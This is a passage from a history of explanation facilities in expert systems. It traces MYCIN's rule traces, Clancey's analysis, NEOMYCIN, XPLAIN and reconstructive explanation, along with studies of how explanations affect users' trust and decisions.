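The rule contains only the two ends of this chain, and MYCIN had no parameter for leukopenia. The clause about the complete blood count is another screening clause, since without that count there is no white count to ask about. Clancey describes MYCIN's rules as links without labels. An author could write a rule that no blood count means no white count, but the rule language could not state that the white count is part of the blood count.

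A specialist would probably supply the missing steps without noticing, but a student would see only a number and three Latin names. The rule on protein in the cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, could be hard even for a physician. It divides the protein level into five ranges and, for each range, gives certainty factors for some or all of four kinds of infection: bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous. An expert summarized the rule for Clancey by saying that a level below 40 suggests a viral infection and a level above 100 suggests one of the other three. When asked for the underlying principle, the expert said that an infection in the membranes stimulates protein production. MYCIN could print the whole rule accurately, but the program contained neither the summary nor the principle.

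### Strategy: why one question comes before another

In one consultation, MYCIN asked about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, epiglottitis, ear infections, removal of the spleen, and burns, in that order. It was going through the rules about possible organisms in numerical order and asking the questions each one required, whereas a physician would have grouped the questions around the suspected organisms.

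MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids because RULE535 comes before RULE543, and the numbers reflected only the order in which someone had entered the rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) calls this order "fixed, but completely arbitrary". If a physician had asked why alcoholism came first, the only faithful answer would have been the order of the two rule numbers.

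The rule writers chose the order of clauses within a rule deliberately. RULE543 first requires that the infection is meningitis and only later that it is bacterial. The order makes no logical difference, since all the clauses must hold, but the interpreter works through them in sequence, so the order determines what the program investigates first. The rule writers put meningitis first because it is the more general diagnosis, and it makes sense to establish that before looking at its varieties. MYCIN stored the order but not the reason for it, so it could not explain to a physician why it considered meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial.

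Clancey recovered the plan by listing MYCIN's goals in the order the interpreter settled them. The program first decided whether there was an infection, then which kind, then whether any cultures were contaminated and whether any showed significant growth, and then which organisms they contained. It then looked for organisms the cultures had not revealed, again going from meningitis to bacterial meningitis to particular bacteria. Most physicians would recognise this as a reasonable procedure, but it was spread over the clauses of many rules, and WHY displayed only one rule at a time.

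### A faithful trace that puzzles the reader

Support, structure and strategy are all missing from a short dialogue that Clancey prints. MYCIN's question 23 is whether a patient called J. Smith is a compromised host. The physician types WHY three times and gets three rules:

- RULE343: if J. Smith is not a compromised host, it is definite (1.0) that J. Smith is not immunosuppressed.
- RULE395: if J. Smith is not immunosuppressed, it is definite (1.0) that J. Smith has not received corticosteroids.
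- RULE543: if J. Smith is receiving corticosteroids, there is evidence that the organisms causing the infection are *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1). The program has already established the other three clauses, which are that the infection is meningitis, that there is only circumstantial evidence, and that the meningitis is bacterial.

The answers are faithful to what the interpreter did. RULE543 depended on whether the patient had taken steroids, RULE395 could establish this, and the interpreter worked back to the question about the compromised host. But a physician would expect the medical explanation to run the other way, because steroids weaken the immune response and so make the patient a compromised host. The program instead uses a broad judgement about the patient's defences to infer whether the patient has taken steroids, which is usually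 easy to find out directly.

RULE343 and RULE395 were probably written to save questions. If the patient is not a compromised host, the program can skip all the questions about immunosuppression, steroids and other causes of weak defences. RULE543 contains the medical evidence, but the trace prints all three rules in the same way. It also omits the reason steroids point to these particular organisms, which is that the organisms normally live in the body and spread when its defences fail.

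The physician answers no to question 23, a general question about whether J. Smith is compromised. After the consultation, the physician asks whether MYCIN considered steroids, and the program replies that it had already established that the steroid clause of RULE543 was false. Two more questions lead back through RULE395 to question 23. The physician's answer had in effect told the program that J. Smith had received no steroids. If the patient had been taking them and the physician hadn't thought of the patient as compromised, MYCIN would have treated a false conclusion as certain. A physician who asked could have found this error from the trace, even though the trace did not make the reasoning easy to understand.

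### When the experts cannot explain either

MYCIN lacked the reasons behind its rules, but Clancey found that when he asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not either. Others produced reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they had consciously taken. He gives no count of physicians or rules, so this is an informal observation. His explanation is that the intermediate steps are the same in every ordinary case, so an expert doesn't need to go through them each time. Some experts may never have learned them.

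This changes what we can fairly demand of a program. If a physician goes directly from "under 8" to "no tetracycline", a program that does the same and reports it explains its reasoning at least as well as the physician could. Clancey regards the basic link between a finding and a diagnosis as psychologically real. If MYCIN had given tetracycline's effect on bone as its reason, it would have misreported how it reached its advice.

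Unlike MYCIN, physicians can look up the reason for a rule, ask a colleague, or notice that the rule's assumptions no longer hold. Clancey mentions an outbreak of meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients normally encountered it only by visiting the San Joaquin Valley, but unusual winds had carried the organisms to the Bay Area. An expert could understand the new cases by thinking about how the disease spreads. A program whose rule depended on travel to the valley would have had no other knowledge to reason from.

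The sensible standard for an explanation therefore depends on its purpose. To check routine advice, a physician may need only the facts and rules that the program used. Anyone learning a rule, revising it or deciding to break it needs its justification. Unlike a trace, which only has to match what the program did, a justification has to be true of the world, and people can believe a false one for a long time. Medical students learned that low glucose in the cerebrospinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biological research has discredited that explanation, but the rule still works and the phrase still helps students remember it. If MYCIN's builders had stored the phrase with the rule, the program would have printed a plausible but false reason for a correct conclusion.

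Clancey later became more cautious about justifications. In the 1970s he and his colleagues had thought of them as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993 he was calling them "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it right.

Clancey decided against writing the causal steps into the rules, because many steps in an infection cannot be confirmed directly, and physicians often work out how an organism entered the body only after they know what it is. A program that had to establish each step on the way to a diagnosis would get stuck. He concluded that support had to be stored alongside the working rules, partly duplicating them, whereas structure and strategy could be taken out of the rules and written down separately.

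### NEOMYCIN

Clancey and Reed Letsinger did this in a new program, which their paper *NEOMYCIN* describes as a reorganised and extended version of MYCIN's knowledge base, designed for teaching and intended as a psychological model of diagnosis. The work took many hours of consultation with MYCIN's original authors, who had to explain what their clauses were for.

NEOMYCIN's strategy is in metarules, which are rules about what to do next. Davis had introduced metarules to MYCIN, but his were still about particular diseases. One of them, for pelvic abscess, puts the rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before those that mention gram-positive rods. It leaves out the principle behind this order, which is to consider common causes first. The corresponding metarules in NEOMYCIN refer only to common and unusual causes. For bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the unusual causes, such as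 gram-negative rods, in a separate classification of diseases. The same metarule can then work for any disease in the classification.

In *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983) describe the explanation facility they built on this design. By then NEOMYCIN had 74 metarules grouped under 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis or asking general questions, and none of them mentioned medicine. Each metarule has a premise that determines when it applies and an action that may start another task. The program records every task it starts and every metarule that succeeds, much as MYCIN kept its history tree. When a user types WHY, it prints the current task and the premise of the metarule that led to it, with the patient's details filled in where possible.

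In the printed consultation, the patient is Mary, a 42-year-old woman with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. At question 17, NEOMYCIN asks whether she has been in hospital recently, and the user types WHY. The program replies that it is trying to round out the diagnostic information by looking generally into her medical history, and that some general questions it has not yet asked could help with the diagnosis. MYCIN would have printed a rule about some organism, whereas NEOMYCIN explains where the question fits in the whole procedure, which a student could also use on another patient.

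The answers also show how one strategy applies to different situations. The program asks whether Mary has a fever because it is testing for infection, which is strongly associated with fever. Ten questions later it asks about a history of granulomas, small clusters of inflamed tissue, because these would make tuberculosis more likely. Both questions are part of testing a hypothesis. The program prints the metarules that direct the consultation, so its explanations are faithful for the same reason as MYCIN's. If Clancey had only attached descriptions of a physician's strategy to MYCIN's existing reasoning, the explanations would have been easier to follow but untrue.

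But once every decision about strategy was explicit, the program could explain far too many of them. When a user asked how it was testing for tuberculosis, it listed the rules it had applied and added after each one that it had thoroughly considered any recent findings. The builders had chosen this level of detail partly for debugging, and did not yet have a way to decide what a given user would want to know. They also found that some decisions were still hidden in ordinary code, so they rewrote MYCIN's functions for acquiring data and applying rules as tasks and metarules. This made the account more complete, though they admit that most users learn nothing useful from the reasons for such low-level steps. Trials with the program also suggested that people need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate an explanation of strategy.

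NEOMYCIN could explain a question by citing a metarule, but it could not explain why the metarules were in a certain order or why they were good ones. In Clancey's example, the metarules for exploring a group of diseases make the program consider a disease's neighbours in the classification before its subtypes, but the program contains no reason for this order. MYCIN had unexplained decisions of this kind in the clause order of hundreds of rules. NEOMYCIN reduced them to the order and content of 74 metarules, which a person can read in an afternoon. Still, any program that acts on a strategy will follow some part of it without being able to explain why.

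Despite these omissions, MYCIN's design had advantages. In a postscript, Clancey credits the uniform rules with making the program quick to build and test at a time when nobody knew much about building expert systems. MYCIN gave good advice without the missing knowledge. Because its medical knowledge was written out explicitly, Clancey could examine it and see what was missing.

### Explaining steps, knowledge and control

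Other researchers reached a similar view of what had gone wrong. Chandrasekaran, Tanner and Josephson (1989), in *Explaining control strategies in problem solving*, argue that most methods of building such systems force the builder to express knowledge and control at such a low level that high-level explanations become difficult. Chandrasekaran (1990), in *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving*, divides a program's explanations of its own decisions into three types. He made up the examples below to illustrate them.

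| Type | What it explains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trace-based explanation | How the data of a case led to a decision | The patient has cholestasis (blocked bile flow) because of high bilirubin, jaundice and an X-ray that suggests an obstruction |
| Knowledge justification | Why an element of the knowledge base is correct | Why high bilirubin indicates cholestasis at all |
| Strategic explanation | Why the program pursued some possibilities and not others | The program ignored portal hypertension because it had ruled out circulatory diseases, and it does not consider special cases of what it has ruled out |

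MYCIN's WHY and HOW gave trace-based explanations. Knowledge justification corresponds to what Clancey calls support, and strategic explanation to what he calls strategy. What he calls structural knowledge has no explanation type of its own, but the other explanations depend on it. For instance, the answer about portal hypertension works only if the program records that it is a circulatory disease.

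The types also differ in when a builder can prepare them. The builder can't write trace-based and strategic explanations in advance, because they depend on what happens in a consultation and there are too many possible consultations. But the builder can attach a justification to a rule when entering it. The form of the justification depends on where the rule came from. Chandrasekaran allows for rules taken from a textbook, generalised from past cases or derived from an understanding of the underlying process.

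Most commercial products offered only the first type of explanation. Tong's 1990 paper *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* reports that almost all commercial shells, the packages sold for building expert systems, had adopted explanations of the kind MYCIN gave. To explain the rules themselves, most relied on canned text that the builder wrote for each rule. Like a comment in ordinary code, this text could go out of date when a builder changed the rule.

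## Recording the reasons beforehand or composing them afterwards

William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), kept explanations from going out of date by reversing the usual order. His system started with the medical reasons, and a program derived the working code from them and saved the derivation. Other researchers instead let an explanation differ from the steps a program had taken if a different account would suit the reader better.

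### The Digitalis Therapy Advisor

Digitalis drugs strengthen and steady the heartbeat. They are hard to prescribe because an effective dose is close to a poisonous one, the signs of poisoning are subtle, and patients differ widely. In the 1970s Pauker, Silverman and Gorry built a program at MIT, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, that recommended a dose and later adjusted it to the patient's response. The starting dose was lower for patients with conditions that made them more sensitive to the drug.

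Swartout gave this program an explanation facility that translated its code into English. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) recounts how, in the spring of 1979, he asked medical students and fellows to run the program and say their questions aloud, and answered them himself. Some asked how the program calculated a figure, which the facility could explain. Some were unsure what a term meant, such as whether kidney function counts as stable if it is abnormal but not changing. Others wanted a reason. When one person asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, Swartout gave an answer the facility could not have given, that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

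The program could only describe what its code did. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disease, it printed that it had added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions", removed it from the "degradable conditions", set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added myxedema to the "reasons of reduction". Only the factor of reduction mattered to the patient, and a physician had to guess from it that the program was going to lower the dose. The other three steps were record keeping. Swartout compares such a program to a recipe, which a cook can follow to bake a good cake without knowing why it includes baking powder. The programmer had used medical knowledge to write the code, but the program didn't need that knowledge to run.

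### From a goal to a blood test

XPLAIN's automatic programmer, called the Writer, produces the advice program from two bodies of knowledge. The domain model contains facts and causes of the kind medical students learn in class. For example, too much digitalis increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Low potassium and high calcium in the blood also increase automaticity. The domain model does not include what to do about any of this. The Writer gets that from the domain principles, which are general methods of the kind students pick up later from experienced physicians.

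The Writer starts with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it down into more specific goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. From there it goes on as follows:

1. It looks for a principle with a matching goal and finds one for anticipating the toxicity of any drug. The principle contains a pattern, called the domain rationale, and a method. The pattern describes a finding that causes some dangerous change, where too much of the drug causes the same change. The method is to reduce the dose if the finding is present and otherwise to maintain it.
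2. It compares the pattern with the domain model. Digitalis fits as the drug and ventricular fibrillation as the dangerous change. Two findings fit, high calcium and low potassium. Further conditions exclude the drug level itself as a finding, prevent the same finding from matching twice, and require that the effects of the finding and the drug at least add up.
3. It fills in the method once for each match. The result is one instruction to reduce the dose if calcium is high and another to reduce it if potassium is low.
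4. It works out what should happen if a patient has both. One principle puts the two checks in sequence, so that the patient gets both reductions. Before using it, the Writer checks in the domain model that neither finding causes the other, since the program would then reduce the dose twice for a single problem. It also requires each reduction to multiply the dose by a constant below 1, because repeated subtraction could make the dose negative.
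5. It continues until only built-in operations are left, such as multiplying two numbers or setting a variable. In Swartout's example, the finished code compares a patient's calcium level of 13 with a threshold of 11, finds it too high, and multiplies the dose by 0.8, which lowers it from 0.25 to 0.20.

The Writer saves all this in a tree called the refinement structure, with the goal of administering digitalis at the top and the built-in operations at the bottom. It also saves what matched each pattern.

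When the advice program asks for the patient's potassium level and the physician types "why", XPLAIN finds the current step and the goal above it. It first prints the goal, to anticipate digitalis toxicity. It then translates the pattern into English with the matches filled in: low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and increased digitalis also increases automaticity. Finally, it prints the step itself, to reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the physician asks "why" again at the next question, about calcium, XPLAIN leaves out what the physician has just read and adds that calcium works the same way as potassium.

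XPLAIN can also leave record keeping out of its explanations. The builder marks a step in a general method as of interest only to programmers, and every piece of code the Writer generates from that step inherits the mark. A builder working on finished code would have to mark each piece separately.

The saved principles also allow more general answers. When a user asked the old program how it checked for sensitivities, it listed six, from calcium to advanced age, without explaining what they had in common. XPLAIN can instead print the principle, which is to reduce the dose if the patient has a finding that causes a dangerous change also caused by increased digitalis. It then lists the findings it considers: high calcium, low potassium and damage to the heart muscle. Swartout attributes the improvement mainly to the saved derivation, since the routines that turned it into English were fairly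 simple.

### What the saved derivation guarantees

While the advice program is running, it only compares numbers and adjusts the dose. It doesn't reason about automaticity, so XPLAIN's answer to "why" explains how the code came to be written. That explanation is faithful because the reasons determined the code. If a builder removed the link between low potassium and automaticity from the domain model and ran the Writer again, the potassium check would disappear from the program along with its explanation. Deleting a canned justification, by contrast, would not change how the rule works.

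A faithful justification can still be false. If a link in the domain model is wrong, XPLAIN produces wrong code and a wrong reason for it. But the physician can read the reason and object to it, and the builders may notice the mistake earlier. Swartout found one when he tried to derive the old program's check for myxedema. The check did not fit the principle, because the effect of myxedema does not add to the effects of the other sensitivities. He went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates, but does not make patients more sensitive to it. The old program had made the right kind of adjustment for the wrong reason, and its printed explanation did not reveal this.

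XPLAIN could not explain why low potassium increases automaticity, since the domain model contained only the link. The Writer prompted the developer for any numerical weight it needed, and the 0.8 for high calcium probably came from the developer. A physician could therefore learn why the program reduced the dose but not why it reduced it by a fifth. XPLAIN also could not explain the checks the Writer made in step 4, although whether two effects add up is a medical question. Swartout had rebuilt only parts of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, mainly those that anticipate and assess toxicity.

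### Who supplies the reasons

Someone has to supply XPLAIN with the domain model and the principles. Swartout first planned to write out the derivation by hand because he thought automatic programming would be too difficult. He changed his mind when he found that a representation good enough for explaining the program was almost good enough for generating it. He suspects this is true in general, and that there is therefore no easier way to get explanations based on an understanding of the program.

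That is encouraging for automatic programming but less so for anyone who just wants a program explained. Before the Writer could produce anything, XPLAIN's builders had to work out how to represent the principles and the model, which was a major part of the effort. MYCIN's builders needed only the rules. Clancey found that physicians often could not give the reasons for rules they followed, and the Writer cannot derive a rule from reasons that nobody can state. XPLAIN is therefore best suited to subjects whose causes are well understood, such as the effects of a drug on the heart. Some of the work can be reused. The principle for anticipating toxicity does not mention digitalis, so a builder could combine it with a model of another drug.

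In *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, Fennel and Johannes recommend that builders write rules in the form "IF, THEN, BECAUSE" and collect the reasons in the first interviews with an expert, which often yield better explanations than working rules. This approach takes less work, since each reason is only one sentence. But the interpreter does not use the BECAUSE part, so the reason can go out of date as easily as canned text.

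### Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout moved to the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California, where researchers extended his approach in a project called Explainable Expert Systems. In the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris wrote that existing expert systems had three flaws: their rules mixed facts, methods and terminology; the systems kept no record of their design; and their explanation facilities could not take part in a dialogue.

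One of the project's prototypes, the Program Enhancement Advisor, suggests changes that make a LISP program easier to read or maintain. It may recommend replacing the function `setq` with `setf`. Both assign values, but `setq` works only on simple variables, which are named by symbols, while `setf` also works on generalized variables, such as the first element of a list. In a conventional expert system, the builder would have entered "replace `setq` with `setf`" as a rule, and the program could only have repeated that rule when asked to explain the recommendation.

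The new system derives this advice. One of its plans is to improve a given characteristic of a program by applying the transformations that improve that characteristic. The goal of improving maintainability matches this plan. The domain model defines a transformation as improving maintainability if the new construct has a more general use than the old one, as when `setf` replaces `setq`. The system saves these steps, so a user who asks about the recommendation can learn that `setf` is the more general construct.

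The project also added a technique that XPLAIN lacked: if no plan fits a goal, the system can restate the goal in equivalent terms. In the model, for example, every transformation is either local, meaning the system can find a place for it by looking at a single expression, or distributed, meaning it has to look at several places. The system can therefore split a goal about all transformations into one goal for each kind. It records these restatements too, so it can explain how a specific action follows from a general principle.

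Paris concedes that some programmers may not agree that `setf` makes a program easier to maintain, and argues that the reason matters most when they disagree. A programmer who learns that the advice is about generality can ignore the advice if they decide that generality isn't worth much in a short program.

People also misunderstand explanations, and a facility built on templates has only one way of explaining each thing. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, addressed this with a system that plans its explanations, choosing from a large set of strategies. It records its goals, the strategies it used and its assumptions. Suppose it has told a user that `setf` can assign a value to a generalized variable, assuming that the user knows the term "generalized variable". If the user replies that this makes no sense, the system can find that assumption in its record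 and define the term from the domain model. Without the record, it could not identify which part of its answer had likely caused the confusion.

### Leaving steps out

XPLAIN could omit details but did not deliberately distort anything, and Swartout wondered whether it should. The old Digitalis Therapy Advisor reduced the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium fell below a threshold, while the latest version reduced it more the lower the potassium was. A teacher might explain the threshold rule first, although it is no longer correct, to prepare the student for the more complicated one. Swartout suggested that a system could keep its old versions to use as such "white lies" and afterwards explain how the current version differs.

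Weiner's program BLAH (1980) drew on studies of how people explain decisions, choices and plans to one another. According to Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, BLAH could summarise a whole chain of reasoning in a single statement, whereas MYCIN usually explained one rule at a time. BLAH also presented the differences between alternatives before their similarities, as people do. To explain a choice between two antibiotics, such a program would first state that one is safer for the kidneys, then that both work against the organism. This order helps the listener even if the program's reasoning followed a different order.

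Wallis and Shortliffe worked instead on how much to tell a particular reader. MYCIN had let users add a number to WHY to get a summary of several rules, but few did. In the new prototype, users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10, and the builder scores every concept for complexity and for importance. The program then follows its chain of causes and mentions the concepts whose complexity lies between the user's expertise and a limit two points higher. A request for more detail raises the limit by two points. The program always mentions the two ends of the chain and any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's expertise.

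The printed example explains how hyperparathyroidism, overactivity of the parathyroid glands, leads to kidney stones. The last three columns show which concepts the program mentions to users with an expertise of 3 or 6.

| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
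| Elevated cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | no | no | no |
| Increased activity of osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Hypercalcemia (too much calcium in the blood) | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Increased calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | no | no | no |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | yes | yes | yes |

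A user who rates their own expertise at 3 reads that hyperparathyroidism causes hypercalcemia, which causes kidney stones. At 6, hypercalcemia is too simple to fall within the range, but the program includes it because its importance of 8 is exactly two points above the user's expertise. At 7, the same rules would exclude hypercalcemia, one of the two most important concepts in the chain. The user would read about cyclic AMP, osteoclasts and calcium in the urine, but not about calcium in the blood. Wallis and Shortliffe wanted later versions to calculate the scores from the structure of the knowledge, but in the prototype the builder had to supply them.

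When the program leaves out a concept, it joins the neighbouring ones in a broader statement. Every such statement follows from rules in the chain, so the user reads a shortened version of the program's reasoning, with nothing invented. But the shortened version can sound more certain than the rules justify. For example, the user reads only that hypercalcemia causes kidney stones, but the three rules connecting them have certainty factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 1, which give 0.45 when multiplied as MYCIN would.

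In another case, the prototype's explanation reverses the direction of its reasoning. A doctor can test the fluid around a fetus for bilirubin, a product of the breakdown of red blood cells. If the level is high, the program reasons from effect to cause and infers fetal hemolysis, the breakdown of the fetus's red blood cells. When a user asks why bilirubin implies hemolysis, the program explains from cause to effect that hemolysis releases bilirubin into the fetal circulation and some of it passes into the fluid. It adds that the inference back to hemolysis is less certain, because the mother's blood can also get into the fluid after an injury or an earlier test.

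The prototype's explanation follows the medical order, unlike MYCIN's trace about steroids. It also lists the other possible causes, which shows why the program's own inference is weaker. The sentence about bilirubin passing into the fluid is canned text attached to a rule, so part of this explanation comes from outside the chain of inference.

### Reconstructive explanation

Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, distinguishes explanation that describes a reasoning process from explanation that is itself a problem-solving process. Wallis and Shortliffe's program still belongs mostly to the first kind, since it selects from a chain of rules that the program reasons with. Michael Wick and William Thompson argued for the second kind in a 1989 conference paper, *Reconstructive Explanation*, and a longer journal article, *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). They object that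 existing explanations are little more than traces, which suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than its users. An effective explanation, they argue, often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add information that supports the result. They therefore treat explaining as a separate and difficult problem, which a program solves with additional knowledge about the field.

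MYCIN's RULE543, for example, treats steroids as evidence for *E. coli* in bacterial meningitis. A reconstructed explanation could start with the diagnosis and add the medical reason missing from the trace, that steroids let bacteria already in the body spread. It would leave out the screening clauses and the order in which the interpreter tried its rules. Most readers would learn more from it than from the trace, although the interpreter never used the medical reason.

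Human experts also often work out the reasons for their decisions afterwards, as some of Clancey's physicians did. Fennel and Johannes think people explain better than programs because they can convey both their general goals and the details, with the details "slanted" towards the goals. If we accept such explanations from a specialist, it may seem unfair to hold a program to a stricter standard. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, applied reconstructive explanation to manufacturing, where a machinist may care more about whether a plan is sound than about how a program found it.

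But a reconstructed explanation is post-hoc in the sense defined earlier, and it can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose an advice program contains RULE535 but no rule about steroids. It lists *E. coli* because someone entered that the patient is an alcoholic. A separate explanation program with wider medical knowledge finds that the patient also takes steroids, and gives the account above. The account is medically sound, so the physician accepts it. If the entry about alcoholism was a typing error, the physician could have found it in the trace but not in the explanation.

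Swartout had seen a related danger in using a program to analyse existing code and infer the principles behind it. Such a program would make it possible to explain code written without explanation in mind, but it would need about as much knowledge as XPLAIN. It could also infer the wrong principles, because more than one set might fit the same code. XPLAIN avoids this problem because it records the principles the Writer used.

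Wick and Thompson answer the objection by appealing to the purpose of an explanation. Maintenance engineers need the trace and can still have it, but users need to see that a result is well supported, and the program's detailed steps are often a poor way to show this. Their model also keeps some connection to those steps, since the explanation depends on the line of reasoning as well as on the additional knowledge. How much protection this gives depends on how strict the connection is. An explanation limited to the facts about the patient that the advice program had used could not cite the steroids in the example, but one that only has to end at the same conclusion could.

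Contemporaries understood the connection between explanation and reasoning to be loose. According to Fennel and Johannes, Wick and Thompson argue that an explanation may not reflect the reasoning at all, and require the explanation program to be able to solve the original problem itself. If this second program reaches the same diagnosis from other knowledge, the physician has more reason to believe the diagnosis, but learns very little about whether the first program reasoned well. Fennel and Johannes take a middle position and accept artificially constructed explanations that don't reflect the whole reasoning process, as long as these give at least a feeling for the structure of the problem and the way the program searched.

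Giving engineers the trace and users the reconstruction works as long as only engineers need to find mistakes. In medicine, users often need to find them too. The physician at the terminal is responsible for the patient and may be the only person who knows that an entry is wrong, for example that a patient recorded as a drinker does not drink. An engineer reading the trace a month later could confirm that every rule had worked correctly but could not detect the false entry.

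## What explanations did for the people who read them

The dispute over traces and reconstructions was about what users need, but builders seldom tested what users did with an explanation. The MYCIN group did ask physicians what they wanted.

### What physicians asked for

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, report on a questionnaire that 146 physicians filled in. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians, none of whom chose to attend. The physicians rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should be like, from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important). Seven of them give the picture:

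| The program should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

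Explanation ranked first among the 15 statements. None of them required a program to be right as often as a specialist, so the low ratings for infallibility don't show that physicians cared more about explanations than about good advice. Teach and Shortliffe took the answers to mean that physicians would accept a program as good as a human expert, provided it could also explain itself and was easy to work with.

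The two preferences make sense together, because a physician who expects a program to be wrong sometimes needs a way to notice its errors. An explanation might provide one, but a questionnaire can't establish whether it does.

The sample was also narrow. The first group had signed up for a course taught by researchers who were developing such programs, fewer than half of the second group replied, and nearly everyone had academic ties. The registrants' enthusiasm probably did not produce the result, since ratings on this scale hardly differed between subgroups. But 46% of the physicians had no experience with computers, so many were rating a feature they had probably never seen. Teach and Shortliffe nevertheless recommended that a system justify its advice in terms "that are understandable and persuasive", and warned that physicians would probably reject dogmatic advice.

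### Good advice that stayed off the wards

MYCIN could already explain its advice, the feature that physicians rated highest, and its builders also had evidence that the advice was good. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979, compared the program with clinicians at choosing drugs for acute infectious meningitis before the organism had been identified. The study evaluated prescriptions, so it provides evidence about MYCIN's medical knowledge but little about its WHY and HOW explanations.

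The group had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards, but according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN book, they never did. In 1978 they retired the infectious disease knowledge base, even though studies had found its decisions excellent. The chapter attributes the retirement to "unanticipated lessons regarding clinical implementation".

The survey came too late to influence that decision, but its recommendations suggest what such lessons were. Teach and Shortliffe advise builders to have the program replace something physicians already do, so that it takes no extra time, and to make it available when and where physicians make decisions. MYCIN instead required a long consultation at a terminal. Teach and Shortliffe add that a single shortcoming can make an otherwise well-designed system unacceptable.

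MYCIN gave good advice and could explain it, but that was not enough to get it into routine use. No one knows whether physicians would have liked the program less without explanations, because the MYCIN group never tried either version on a ward.

### Explanations and acceptance

Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) wrote in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* that people had assumed since MYCIN that knowledge-based systems must explain themselves, although no theory explained why users would consult the explanations. They proposed studying separately whether people use explanations, what they learn from them, how they perceive the system, and how they make decisions. This separation is useful because a user can come to think better of a system without making better decisions.

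Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, studied the third kind of effect. They noted that there was still little evidence that explanations made users more confident in a system's advice. In their laboratory experiment, twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system offered trace, justification and strategy explanations, which correspond roughly to Chandrasekaran's three types. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

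Ye and Johnson found that a MYCIN-style trace was not the most convincing kind of explanation, which supports Clancey's view that readers miss the reasons behind rules. But they measured changes in belief, so an auditor who became more willing to accept a wrong conclusion would also count as a success. They expected the result to hold in other fields where decisions matter and are hard to check. A persuasive explanation of bad advice would do the most damage in those fields.

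### When people ask for an explanation

In their 1999 review *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat concluded that explanations matter to users mainly when something looks anomalous, when they want to learn, or when they lack a specific piece of knowledge they need for the problem. Well-designed explanations improved performance and learning in the reviewed studies. But users would not consult an explanation if getting it took too much effort, so Gregor and Benbasat recommended showing explanations automatically where this was unobtrusive, or putting them behind a link.

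MYCIN's users had to type WHY or HOW to get an explanation. This suggests that physicians who noticed something odd would ask for one, but those who saw nothing wrong with a bad recommendation would not, even though they needed it more.

Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, report that users' knowledge of a field affects which explanations they choose and why they look for them. The paper also criticises earlier research for relying on simulated systems, which Ye and Johnson had used.

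A language model's reasoning trace, or a summary of it, often appears without the user asking for it. This removes most of the effort of getting an explanation, and it also shows explanations to people who had no doubts.

### Accepting more and judging better

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experimental evidence that explanations can make people rely on advice more without improving the decisions they make with it. This evidence counts against a claim in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues for the American defence research agency DARPA, that persuasion comes only as a consequence of understanding how an AI system works and what mistakes it can make. If that claim were true, people who accept advice more readily after an explanation would also be better at telling good advice from bad.

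A little arithmetic separates the two effects. Let R be the share of right answers that a reader accepts and W the share of wrong answers. If half the answers are right, the reader judges correctly in this share of cases:

(R + 1 − W) / 2

An explanation that raises R and W equally makes the reader more trusting but no more accurate. Accuracy improves only if R minus W increases.

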